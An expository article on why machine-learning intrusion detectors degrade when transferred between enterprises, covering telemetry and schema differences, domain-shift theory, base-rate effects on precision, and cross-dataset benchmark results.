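# Why machine-learning intrusion detectors lose accuracy when moved between enterprises

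## What a learned intrusion detector reads, and what changes at a new site

An intrusion detector is software that examines records of activity on an organisation's computers and networks and raises an alert when the activity looks like an attacker's. Older detectors compare the records with handwritten rules. A learned detector uses a statistical model fitted to past data. Vendors and researchers have built such models to find malware, misuse of stolen passwords, and lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to others inside a network.

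A learned intrusion detector reads telemetry, the records that operating systems and security products keep of logins, processes, files and network connections. A site is one organisation's deployment, with its own network, users, products and settings. Transfer means training a detector on data from a source site and then using it at a target site. Rahman (2026), in *CSTS*, writes that models which work well in one enterprise frequently degrade in another, even when the attackers behave alike. Rahman attributes this to differences in what identifiers mean, in the mix of roles, and in telemetry coverage (which events on which machines leave a record, and in what detail). Rahman uses the claim there as the premise for a proposed common data format, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. Following a single event through a detector shows why the claim might be true.

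### From a login to an alert

Suppose an administrator logs in to a file server from her laptop through Remote Desktop, which shows her the server's screen. Windows records the logon on the server as event 4624, according to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*. The record contains the account's name, domain and security identifier (SID), a unique value that Windows gives each account. It also contains a numeric logon type, which is 10 for Remote Desktop and 5 for a background service starting up, and may include the laptop's address and name.

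An agent, a small program belonging to a security product, collects the record and sends it to a central store. In many companies that store is a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects and searches logs from many products. A parser there splits the record into fields according to a schema, which defines the names, types and layout that the store requires. Another program then computes counts, such as how many Remote Desktop logins each account made in the past day, or how many different machines each account reached. The model turns these counts into a score, and if the score passes a threshold, an alert goes to the analysts in the security operations centre (SOC).

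Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has a detector built this way. Its model is trained on the previous 21 days of Windows logs and looks for unusually high daily counts of successful logins per account and logon type. Sentinel's anomaly scores run from 0 to 1, and customers can tune the thresholds.

Research detectors often replace the counts with a graph. In *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, Larroche (2025) divides logins or connections into time windows and represents each window as a graph of machines and accounts joined by edges. For an edge of a given type from u to v, a model uses past activity to estimate two probabilities: that a connection of that type from u would go to v, and that one received by v would come from u. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the smaller probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the score is about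 6.9 with natural logarithms. An edge already present in the past data scores zero.

Larroche computes this score twice, once against the whole past and once against the past windows most similar to the present one, and averages the results. A connection that is ordinary on Monday afternoon can therefore look odd late on Saturday night. This design is interesting for transfer because the model's developers trained it on general knowledge graphs and no security data. Every score still depends on the particular network's history, because the probabilities have no meaning without it.

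### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and their inputs

A supervised classifier learns from labeled examples of attacks and benign activity, while an anomaly detector learns only what is normal and flags departures from it. At a new site, the classifier still applies the boundary between attack and benign activity that its developers fitted to the source site's examples of both. The anomaly detector still compares activity with what was normal at the source site, which may be nothing like what is normal at the target.

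Scarce labels limit what a classifier can learn. The most popular public collection of enterprise login data comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) and covers about 16,000 machines over 58 days. Larroche (2026) points out in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* that the labelled malicious logins in this collection all belong to one simulated intrusion, and almost all start from the same machine. A classifier trained on half of them and tested on the other half mostly learns to recognise that one intrusion. Larroche recommends using the data only for detectors that need no labels from it.

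Anomaly detectors avoid the shortage of labels, but they raise false alarms whenever somebody does something rare and legitimate. Commercial ones commonly relearn what is normal at each customer. Sentinel's detector for unusual Remote Desktop logins needs 30 days of the customer's own records before it can raise any incident, according to Microsoft's *Configure the Security Events or Windows Security Events connector for anomalous RDP login detection*. The choice of fields, the length of the window, and the assumption that rare means suspicious still come from outside the customer's site. If an intruder is already inside during those 30 days, their activity also becomes part of the baseline.

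Three kinds of telemetry supply most of the input:

- Flow records, each of which summarises one network connection by its addresses, ports, duration and byte counts. They normally contain no user name.
- Authentication logs, such as event 4624, which tie an account to a machine and a time.
- Endpoint traces, which list what processes did on a machine. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products collect them through their agents, and researchers often join them into a provenance graph, linking processes, files and network sockets by the actions recorded between them.

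Some detectors take more than one. *CyberGFM* (2026), for example, presents an anomaly detector that scores authentications, flows and connections.

Inputs with the same name are not always comparable between sites. Larroche's 2026 paper describes a second public dataset, OpTC, from a simulated enterprise of 1,000 workstations, where endpoint logs exist for only 500 workstations and none of the servers. A connection between two machines with logs appears twice, because each machine records it, while a connection with only one logged machine appears once. Installing logging agents on the remaining machines would therefore raise the connection counts even if activity on the network stayed the same.

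### One login at two enterprises

Suppose the same administrator login happens at Enterprise A, which uses Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, and at Enterprise B, which uses Carbon Black Cloud. The field names come from Microsoft's *DeviceLogonEvents* and Carbon Black's *Auth Event Schema*, but the working habits and network paths are invented for illustration.

| | Enterprise A | Enterprise B |
|---|---|---|
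| Account name | `AccountName` | `auth_username` |
| Account's SID | `AccountSid` | `auth_user_id` |
| Kind of login | `LogonType`, as text | `auth_logon_type`, as a number |
| Address it came from | `RemoteIP` | `auth_remote_ipv4` |
| Is there a record? | Yes, except on some old Windows versions | Only if someone has switched collection on |
| How usual is it? | IT staff do it every day | Rare; staff use other tools |
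| Path | Laptop to file server | Laptop to jump server to file server |

Different field names are the most visible change and probably the least serious, since an engineer can write a translation table. But a careless translation is worse than none. If the parser looks for `LogonType`, finds nothing and fills in a zero, the pipeline runs without an error and every account appears to have made no Remote Desktop logins.

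Identifiers are harder to match between sites. Both products store an account name and a SID, and Carbon Black also has a field for the user principal name, which usually looks like an email address. A detector that counts by one of these at A may have to count by another at B. Even the domain in event 4624 can appear as CONTOSO, contoso.local or CONTOSO.LOCAL, so a program that joins domain and name into a single key can count one person as three users and split their activity among them. Identity resolution, the task of deciding which identifiers refer to the same user, machine or process, also has to handle people with two accounts. If the administrator at B has one account for email and another for servers, cleaning up the names won't reveal that one person owns both.

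A field can also be present but wrong. Broadcom's *The Auth Events Remote Device Name is the Name of the Local Device*, a support article for Carbon Black, describes records that list the local machine's name as the remote machine's because Windows supplied the wrong value. In a graph built from such records, the administrator's login would appear as a server connecting to itself.

Site B may not record the events the detector needs. For example, Carbon Black does not collect login events by default, and customers must enable collection for each policy, according to Carbon Black's *Auth Events API*. A detector that depends on those events will raise no alerts on machines without them, which looks the same to analysts in the SOC as a period without attacks.

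Even if both companies record the login perfectly, it means something different in each. It is one of hundreds that day at A but may be the first in a month at B, and an anomaly detector trained at A has no way to take that into account. A detector trained at B and moved to A would flood analysts with alerts about routine work. Part of the difference comes from the role mix, which is the proportions of office staff, administrators, service accounts, servers and so on at a site. The analyst guide for Elastic's *Unusual Windows Remote User*, a machine-learning rule for rare Remote Desktop users, begins with the question of whether the user belongs to a group that normally logs in this way.

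B makes administrators reach sensitive systems through a jump server, a hardened intermediary machine. The file server therefore records the jump server's address as the source, and a single session produces two logins in a row. A detector that treats a chain of logins as a sign of lateral movement would find that chain in every administrative session at B.

### Counting the errors

Four counts describe how a detector performed at a given threshold. In this invented example, each site has 50 malicious and 100,000 benign logins, and the detector keeps the threshold its developers set at the source site.

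| | Source site | Target site |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Malicious, missed | 10 | 30 |
| Benign, flagged | 500 | 3,000 |
| Benign, passed | 99,500 | 97,000 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, which is 40 of 50 at the source. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, which is 500 of 100,000. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which is 40 of 540, and it is the figure closest to an analyst's daily experience. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is low whenever either is low.

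Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are, so they can change between sites even when the detector is equally good at telling attacks from ordinary work. Suppose the target site had 5 malicious logins instead of 50, and the detector kept its source-site detection rate of 80% and false-positive rate of 0.5%. It would flag 4 attacks and 500 benign logins, and precision would fall from 7.4% to 0.8%.

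AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign item, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. If every score at the target site rose by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but false alarms at the old threshold could multiply. Recalibration, or resetting the threshold or score scale with data from the target site, would fix that, but no threshold works well if AUROC itself has dropped to 0.5.

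A high AUROC is not enough either. In Larroche's 2026 tests on the LANL data, a detector named Argus reached an AUROC of 98.4%, but its average precision, the mean of precision over all levels of recall, was 0.09%. The data contained 702 malicious events among roughly 370 million, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would produce about 370,000 false alarms.

How researchers prepare the data can change these figures as much as a new site might. Argus's developers reported an average precision of 32% on LANL after keeping only logins that used the same authentication protocol as the attackers. On OpTC, they reported an AUROC of 99.7% with 21,731 network flows labelled malicious. Larroche used the attackers' own report and the system logs to narrow these to the 244 flows that belonged to lateral movement, and got an AUROC of 43%, slightly worse than guessing.

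Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, finds the same problem across the wider literature. In one careful comparison, random forests (large collections of decision trees) reached 99.9% accuracy and neural networks reached 98%, while in others some type of neural network came first. Le attributes the conflict to differences in how the studies ran their tests and concludes that benchmark accuracy is not a stable estimate of performance in an enterprise.

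Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the classic statement of this worry in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why so much research on anomaly detection had led to so few working deployments, and pointed to the consequences of errors, the variety of normal network traffic, the difficulty of sound evaluation, and the gap between finding something unusual and telling an operator what it means.

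### A new site or a later date

Detectors also lose accuracy over time when they stay at the same site. Staff leave, software changes and attackers pick up new methods, so a model trained in January fits less well by December. Researchers usually call this drift. It is a different problem from transfer, although both are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

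At a single site, most things, such as account identifiers and product settings, stay the same from one week to the next, and a model that retrains on the last 21 days can follow slow change. At a new site, all of these things change at once, and the model has no history there to retrain on. A single site can also change abruptly. Event 4624 has had three versions, and the one introduced with Windows 10 added a flag for sessions with administrator privileges, so an operating system upgrade can alter the schema at a site that has otherwise stayed the same. A merger can add a second company's network to the first one's logs overnight.

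An experiment can mix the effect of drift over time with the effect of changing sites. If a team trains a detector on one company's logs from 2023 and tests it on another company's logs from 2025, the loss of accuracy reflects both two years of drift and the move. To separate them, the team also needs 2025 logs from the first company. The drop in accuracy from the first company's 2023 logs to its 2025 logs estimates the effect of time, and any further drop on the second company's logs is a better estimate of the effect of changing sites than the total loss.

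## What theory says about moving a detector

The loss that drift over time doesn't explain comes from differences between the two sites. Statisticians sort such differences by which probabilities change. Here x stands for the inputs a detector reads about one item, such as an account's login counts for the past day, and y stands for the item's true label, attack or benign. Each site has its own p(x), how common each combination of inputs is; p(y), how common attacks are; and p(y | x), the chance that an item with given inputs is an attack.

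### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A change in the mix of job roles can cause this. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of office workers' logins and 5% of administrators' logins, because administrators log in to many machines. If administrators produce 2% of benign logins at the source site, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.2%. At a target site where they produce 20%, it is about 1.1%, even though neither group behaves differently.

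In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same, so attacks and benign activity each look as they did before. The same intruders might attack a bank every week and a small manufacturer once a year, using the same tools. If benign activity also looked alike at both companies, a detector moved from the bank to the manufacturer would lose precision only because attacks are rarer there. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) simulates label shift by raising the share of malware in a test set to 80%. Enterprise logs have the opposite imbalance, with a handful of attacks among millions of events.

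In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, so the same input can have different correct labels at different companies. Suppose an account logs in to 40 machines in ten minutes. At one company only an intruder would do that, while at another the vulnerability scanner does it every night.

Security researchers often use looser terms. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, defines all three kinds and then, as is usual in the field, calls them all "concept drift". *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses that term only for changes in what behaviour means, and notes that such a change can invalidate a detector's decision boundary even when the distribution of the observed data stays the same. In that case, comparing the two sites' logs would not reveal the problem.

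The kind of shift a move produces depends partly on the detector's inputs. If the detector also received each account's role, the scanner and the intruder would produce different inputs, and the concept shift in the example would become a covariate shift. Poor telemetry can therefore create concept shift between companies where attackers and staff behave in the same way.

It is also hard to know which kind of shift is present. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift, because that would require knowing p(y | x) at a target site that has no labels. They also assume overlap, meaning that every input that can occur at the target can also occur at the source. This assumption fails if administrators at the target site connect through a jump server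 and nobody at the source site ever did.

### A limit on the error at the target

The best-known theoretical result about transfer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier that sorts items into two classes, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

where error is the share of items that the classifier gets wrong. Developers can estimate the source error with labelled data they already have.

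The quantity d measures how far apart the two sites' inputs are, relative to a particular family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the inputs at each site. The largest difference between those two fractions, over all possible pairs of classifiers, is ½d. This matters because two classifiers can agree on nearly all inputs at the source but disagree often at the target, and then the source data cannot be used to tell which of them is right at the target.

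The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, the one in the family that makes this sum smallest. If λ is large, no single classifier in the family works well at both sites.

The proof compares the detector, h, with the best joint classifier, h\*. Whenever h is wrong at the target, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which they disagree there. That rate is at most their disagreement rate at the source plus ½d. They can disagree at the source only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s source and target errors. With finite samples of logs, the bound has another term that shrinks as the samples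 grow.

Estimating d requires no attack labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to guess which site each record came from. If it does no better than chance, the estimate of d is 0. If it is always right, the estimate is 2, and ½d is 1, so the bound only guarantees that the target error is no more than 100%. This would happen easily with enterprise logs, where an internal address range or a machine naming convention can identify the site. The estimate is also low, because it comes from a simpler measure that never exceeds d, and finding the exact value is computationally intractable for common families of classifiers.

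Removing the telltale fields lowers d but may not lower λ. Suppose 10% of accounts at each of two sites log in to dozens of machines a day, and the sites' logs otherwise match. These accounts all belong to intruders at the source (an unrealistically high share, chosen for easy arithmetic) and to scanners at the target. A detector that flags them has an error rate of zero at the source and 10% at the target, and one that flags nothing has the reverse. No classifier can bring the sum of its source and target errors below 10%, so λ is 10%. The first detector's source error and d are both zero, so λ accounts for all of its loss in accuracy.

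*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that making the inputs from two sites look alike cannot produce a low target error if no single classifier works well at both. It also gives an impossibility result. Two target sites could have identical unlabelled logs even though the busy accounts are scanners at one and intruders at the other. A method that learns labels only from the source site would build the same detector for both, so it cannot guarantee low error at both.

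Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that trying to shrink the distance by reweighting the source data to resemble the target can increase λ by an arbitrary amount without anyone noticing. Stavropoulos proves a sharper bound that removes some of the source error but keeps λ, which is unavoidable in the worst case. Another line of work that Stavropoulos builds on lets a learning algorithm reject a target site when it cannot certify that its classifier will transfer. This seems sensible for a security product, but when the algorithm accepts a site, its guarantee still includes λ.

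Measuring λ requires the target error of the best joint classifier, which can be measured only with labelled attacks and benign items from the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anybody with enough target labels to do this accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier. They ignored λ in their own experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, because praise for a book and praise for a frying pan use many of the same words. Assuming that "logged in to 40 machines" means the same thing at two companies is much less safe, and a company that has never found an intruder has no attack labels to check that assumption.

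### Why the bound does not predict the loss

The bound is a ceiling on target error, so a detector with a 60% ceiling might have an error of 2% or 50%, and a move that raises the ceiling might not change the error. In the experiments of Ben-David and colleagues, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error of a coin toss, when the source category was books or DVDs. More distant categories did give higher error, so the distance had some value for ranking sources. They warned against treating their plots of the bound as numerical estimates of the true error.

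Breitholtz and Johansson later tried to compute such bounds for neural networks. Of the 25 published bounds they reviewed, only three had no terms that require target labels to estimate, and those three assumed both covariate shift and overlap. They then evaluated four bounds on two image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays, which they had set up to satisfy both assumptions. Every bound exceeded 1 until they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation, which made some of the bounds tight. There is little reason to expect either assumption to hold for enterprise logs. *ODD* (2025) observes that the divergence is generally so hard to estimate that theoretical bounds seldom give a usable estimate of target performance.

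Simpler distances do not rank the losses reliably either. *Numerically Stabilized Regularized Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests logistic regression models transferred among three public network datasets, using four traffic features they share. The distance between two datasets was the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions, averaged over the four features. It was 0.54 to 0.67 between datasets and below 0.07 within each one. Yet one transferred model achieved 102% of the F1 of a model trained on the target data, while others fell almost to zero.

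The transferred model behind the 102% figure got an F1 of 0.89. A detector that flagged everything would have got 0.96, because about 93% of the items in that target dataset are malicious. The experiment covered only six pairs of datasets and one kind of model, so it cannot establish how distance and loss are related, but it does show that results can vary widely when the distance is large.

A more basic problem for intrusion detection is that the bound concerns the overall error rate. If a site has ten attacks among a million items, a detector that never raises an alert has an error of 0.001%. A detector could miss all ten attacks, raise almost 10,000 false alerts, and still meet a guarantee that the target error is below 1%. The number itself would be little help to a security team deciding whether to install a detector, but the bound is still useful for reasoning about causes because it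 separates differences in the inputs from differences in what the inputs mean.

### Schema, representation and orientation

Rahman starts from the data pipeline instead, and divides failures of transfer into three types by where they arise:

- Schema failure occurs when fields change name, disappear or change format, and the programs that compute the features break.
- Representational failure occurs when the programs run but the same user, machine, relationship or order of events comes out differently at the two sites.
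- Orientation failure is a change in how a feature relates to attacks, after engineers have dealt with the schema and the representation.

The division is useful in practice because each type of failure has a different remedy. Engineers can fix a schema failure by rewriting the translation between log formats, and a representational failure by resolving identities consistently. For orientation failure, Rahman suggests recalibrating the model, redesigning it, or using domain adaptation, a family of methods for fitting a model to a new site.

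To define orientation, Rahman uses the difference

Δ(f) = mean of feature f over attacks − mean of f over benign items

and calculates it separately at each site. The feature keeps its orientation if Δ(f) has the same sign at both. Suppose f is the number of machines an account reaches in a day. If intruders reach more machines than ordinary accounts at the source and fewer at the target, a detector that relies on f will rank the target's ordinary accounts as more suspicious than its intruders. This is one way for AUROC to fall below 0.5, and Rahman reports reversals of this kind in a simulated transfer. Label shift alone cannot cause one, because each mean in Δ(f) covers only one class and does not depend on how common that class is.

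The three are harder to tell apart at a real company. A missing field is usually easy to spot, although a parser that fills in zeros can hide it. Representational failure can look just like orientation failure. Suppose accounts under an intruder's control reach 12 machines a day on average and benign accounts reach 3, so Δ(f) is +9. Behavior at the target is the same, but the intruders' tools write the domain name in three different forms, and the parser counts each intruder as three users with 4 machines each. Δ(f) falls to +1. Rahman's description of orientation failure includes features that weaken without changing sign, so a team that looked only at the features might retrain the model when the fault is in the parser.

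Rahman's definition avoids this confusion by requiring a stable representation first. A team can therefore diagnose orientation failure only after ruling out the other two categories, which means checking identities against a source outside the logs, such as a staff directory or a list of machines.

Like λ, Δ(f) needs labels from the target, but the benign mean can be estimated without them. Almost everything in an enterprise's logs is benign, so the average over all items is usually very close to the benign mean. The attack mean has to come from real or staged intrusions, and there are never many. If f has a standard deviation of 10 among attack items and the team has five of them, the standard error of the attack mean is about 4.5, so the true Δ(f) could easily be negative even if the measured value is +3. The uncertainty is larger still if all five items belong to one intrusion.

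To test part of this, the team could script one account to log in to ten machines at each site and compare the resulting features. If one pipeline counts ten machines and the other counts four, the fault lies in collection, parsing or identity resolution, because the behaviour was the same. The test cannot show whether ordinary staff at the target also log in to ten machines a day. Rahman's division therefore seems more useful for deciding the order in which to look for faults than for measuring how much each one contributes.

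### A small shift with a large cost

A detector can become unusable at a new site even if it still tends to score attacks higher than benign activity. Suppose its scores for windows of benign activity follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for attacks have mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The developers set the threshold at 3.09, which 0.1% of benign windows exceed. At the target site, the benign mean rises to 1 because routine work looks slightly more suspicious to the detector. Each site has a million benign windows and ten attacks a day.

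| | Source | Target, same threshold | Target, threshold raised to 4.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| False alerts a day | 1,000 | 18,300 | 1,000 |
| True-positive rate | 82% | 82% | 46% |
| Attacks flagged a day | 8.2 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Precision | 0.81% | 0.045% | 0.46% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

Δ for the score itself falls only from 4 to 3, and AUROC falls by less than 0.02. A researcher who reported only AUROC would conclude that the detector had transferred well, but SOC analysts who used to find one real attack in about 120 alerts would now find one in about 2,200.

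Recalibration brings the false alerts back to 1,000 a day, but the detector then misses more than half of the attacks, because benign activity has moved closer to them. The team at the target would notice the extra false alerts within a day from the alert count alone, but without known attacks to test on, they could not tell whether raising the threshold had made the detector miss more attacks.

Scores can also fall. When Rahman set a threshold using data from one recording tool, all 16 time windows from another tool scored below it.

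The 18-fold increase depends on benign scores following a normal distribution, whose tail thins out very quickly. If they followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the same rise of 1 would multiply false alerts by only 2.7. Real scores may have either kind of tail, or neither, so 18 is not necessarily a typical figure.

### The base rate

Precision was poor in this example even before the move, for a reason that Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out in 2000. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, Bayes' theorem gives

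precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, and precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that produced a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would make the base rate 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would still be 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion.

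Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most half of all alarms being false, and thought even that generous. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, since nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Whatever the right figure is, his argument gives developers a reason to set very strict thresholds, which are the most sensitive to a change of site when scores are normally distributed. Suppose the developers in the example had aimed for Axelsson's false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, with a threshold of about 4.26. At the source they would have had 10 false alerts a day and a precision of about 28%, but would have caught only four attacks in ten. The same shift of 1 in the benign mean would raise false alerts 55-fold, to about 550 a day, and reduce precision to 0.7%.

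Axelsson also suspected that the tests of the time could not reveal this problem. In an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the detectors had not met before, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson thought the organisers had varied the attacks between the training and test data but left the background traffic unchanged, so the test would not expose a detector with too narrow a definition of normal traffic. He could not check this because US export restrictions denied him access to the data.

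## Tests that train on one network dataset and score on another

Training a detector on one public dataset and testing it on another changes the background traffic as well as the attacks. Nearly all such tests use flow records. Researchers train the detector on part of one dataset and score it on the rest to get a within-dataset result. They then test it on flows from a second network without retraining, and report how far the score drops.

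The networks are mostly test beds, where researchers run attack tools against their own machines while software generates ordinary traffic. One research group made UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, the last two with traffic from internet-connected devices. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (CIC-IDS2018 from here on) and CIC-DDoS2019. It used a program called CICFlowMeter to turn captured packets into flow records.

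These datasets have different fields, so researchers must either keep only the fields they share or rebuild the flows. A University of Queensland collection rebuilds them from the original packet captures in one format with 43 features. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) uses two datasets from this collection, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2018, and notes that their attack types hardly overlap. For this reason, most studies merge all attacks into one class and test only whether a detector can tell attacks from benign traffic.

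### Results up to 2024

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested seven models on four of the Queensland datasets, training on each and scoring on the other three. For the four supervised models, F1 fell by an average of 56.28 percentage points, from 0.88 to 0.32. For the three unsupervised models, which learned from benign flows only, it fell by 28.33 points, from 0.70 to 0.42.

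The table shows the supervised models' average results on each test dataset. Its last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every flow, which follows from the share of attacks.

| Test dataset | Share of attacks | F1 within the dataset | F1 after transfer | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| ToN-IoT | 64% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 12% | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
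| UNSW-NB15 | 4% | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

On three of the four datasets, the transferred models did worse on average than a detector that flags everything. The nearly perfect within-dataset score on BoT-IoT means little, because flagging everything would also score very well there.

Layeghy and Portmann also found that swapping the training and test datasets could change results greatly. A tree-based model trained on UNSW-NB15 scored 0.95 on BoT-IoT, but the same kind of model trained on BoT-IoT scored 0.05 on UNSW-NB15. Much of this gap comes from the different shares of attacks in the two datasets. Flagging all traffic as an attack would score higher in both cases, with 1.00 on BoT-IoT and 0.08 on UNSW-NB15.

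An analysis using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, found that the model that scored 0.95 relied almost entirely on the highest time-to-live value in a flow. The sending machine puts a time-to-live number in each packet, and every router on the way lowers it by one. The recorded value depends on the sender's operating system and its distance from the recording point, so a rule that high values mean attacks may only identify the attackers' machines in that test bed.

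The smaller drop for unsupervised models is weak evidence that they transfer better. They started from a lower score, and Layeghy and Portmann tested them on data with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, where flagging every flow as an attack scores 0.67. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing the Foundations*, moved four unsupervised methods between CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018. Accuracy dropped by 25.63% on average and AUROC by about 30%, which left the detectors only slightly better than guessing. The AUROC drop is more informative because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the data.

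In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) tested four classifiers on four datasets, including corrected versions of the CIC data. According to Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, the classifiers scored almost perfectly when trained and tested on the same dataset but at chance level when tested on a different one, which Cantone et al. attributed to anomalies in the data. Hakim et al. also report that D'hooge and colleagues found a comparable failure in 2019, for two types of attack and two datasets.

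### Changing the attacks but not the benign traffic

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, advise against transferring whole detectors because benign traffic varies so much between networks. In their framework, XeNIDS, the benign flows for training and testing always come from the same network, and only the attack flows can come from other networks. They list ten combinations of training and test data, which differ in whether the attacks in each come from the same network and belong to the same types. They tried three of these combinations on six well-known datasets, with a separate random forest for each type of attack.

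Detectors trained on CTU13, a collection of botnet traffic, reached an F1 of 0.98 on its own attacks. Against attacks from all the networks, they scored 0.80 on botnets, 0.38 on denial of service (DoS), which floods or ties up a server, and 0.50 on everything else. Detectors trained on ToN-IoT scored 0.82 on botnets, although ToN-IoT contains none. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried every detector on a sample of each unfamiliar attack and then used the best one. The false-positive rate stayed the same because neither the benign flows nor the detectors had changed. The experiment therefore measures how well detectors recognise unfamiliar attacks, but not how many false alarms unfamiliar benign traffic would cause.

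Apruzzese and colleagues also trained detectors on one network's benign flows and another network's attacks, then tested them on more of the same mixture. F1 scores were between 0.986 and 0.999. With UNSW-NB15's benign flows, the detectors reached 0.999 on botnets from other networks but only 0.83 on UNSW-NB15's own botnets.

Scores this high are suspicious because every attack flow came from one network and every benign flow from another, so a detector could do well by recognising the network. Apruzzese and colleagues compared which features mattered most to detectors for one botnet, Rbot, when they combined its flows with benign traffic from four networks. Most of these features differed between detectors, and the researchers could not rule out that the detectors were recognising the network. A company that trains a detector on its own benign traffic and downloaded attacks would face the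 same problem.

### Three transfer tests from 2026

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, moved detectors between CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018. The two datasets share features, attack types and most of their attack tools, but come from different networks. Campos removed IP addresses and other fields likely to reveal the label. The table shows results for random forests and for XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

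| Training data | Test data | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 |

Both models did worse when moved from the 2018 data to the 2017 data. Campos does not explain this in detail, but the different share of attacks in each dataset accounts for some of the drop. By the published counts, 58% of the 2018 flows were attacks, compared with 20% in 2017, because Campos had removed most of the benign 2018 flows to reduce the imbalance. That difference by itself favours precision on the 2018 data.

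The published scores imply that the random forest flagged about 11% of benign flows in the 2018 data and about 8% in the 2017 data, so its higher precision on 2018 did not come from a lower false-positive rate. If the 2018 data had contained the same share of attacks as the 2017 data, its F1 would have been about 0.64 instead of 0.776. The difference in attack share therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the gap between 0.776 and 0.459. It explains almost none of the gap for XGBoost, which flagged 0.1% of benign flows in one direction and 21% in the other.

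The attack types also differ. In Campos's version of the 2017 data, 29% of attack flows belong to a class that combines infiltration with port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The 2018 data has no label for port scans, so a detector's training on it may have included few of them. This could explain some of the lower recall, though Campos does not break down the transfer results by attack.

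When the models also had to name the type of attack, the asymmetry reversed. The random forest scored 0.376 on the 2018 data and 0.759 on the 2017 data. But its recall averaged over all classes was below 0.2 in both directions, so the 0.759 mostly reflects the benign flows that make up 80% of the 2017 data.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, used two datasets that are less alike. Their random forest was 95.08% accurate within UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% within ToN-IoT. Its accuracy was only 38.07% when they trained it on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on ToN-IoT, and 39.54% in the other direction.

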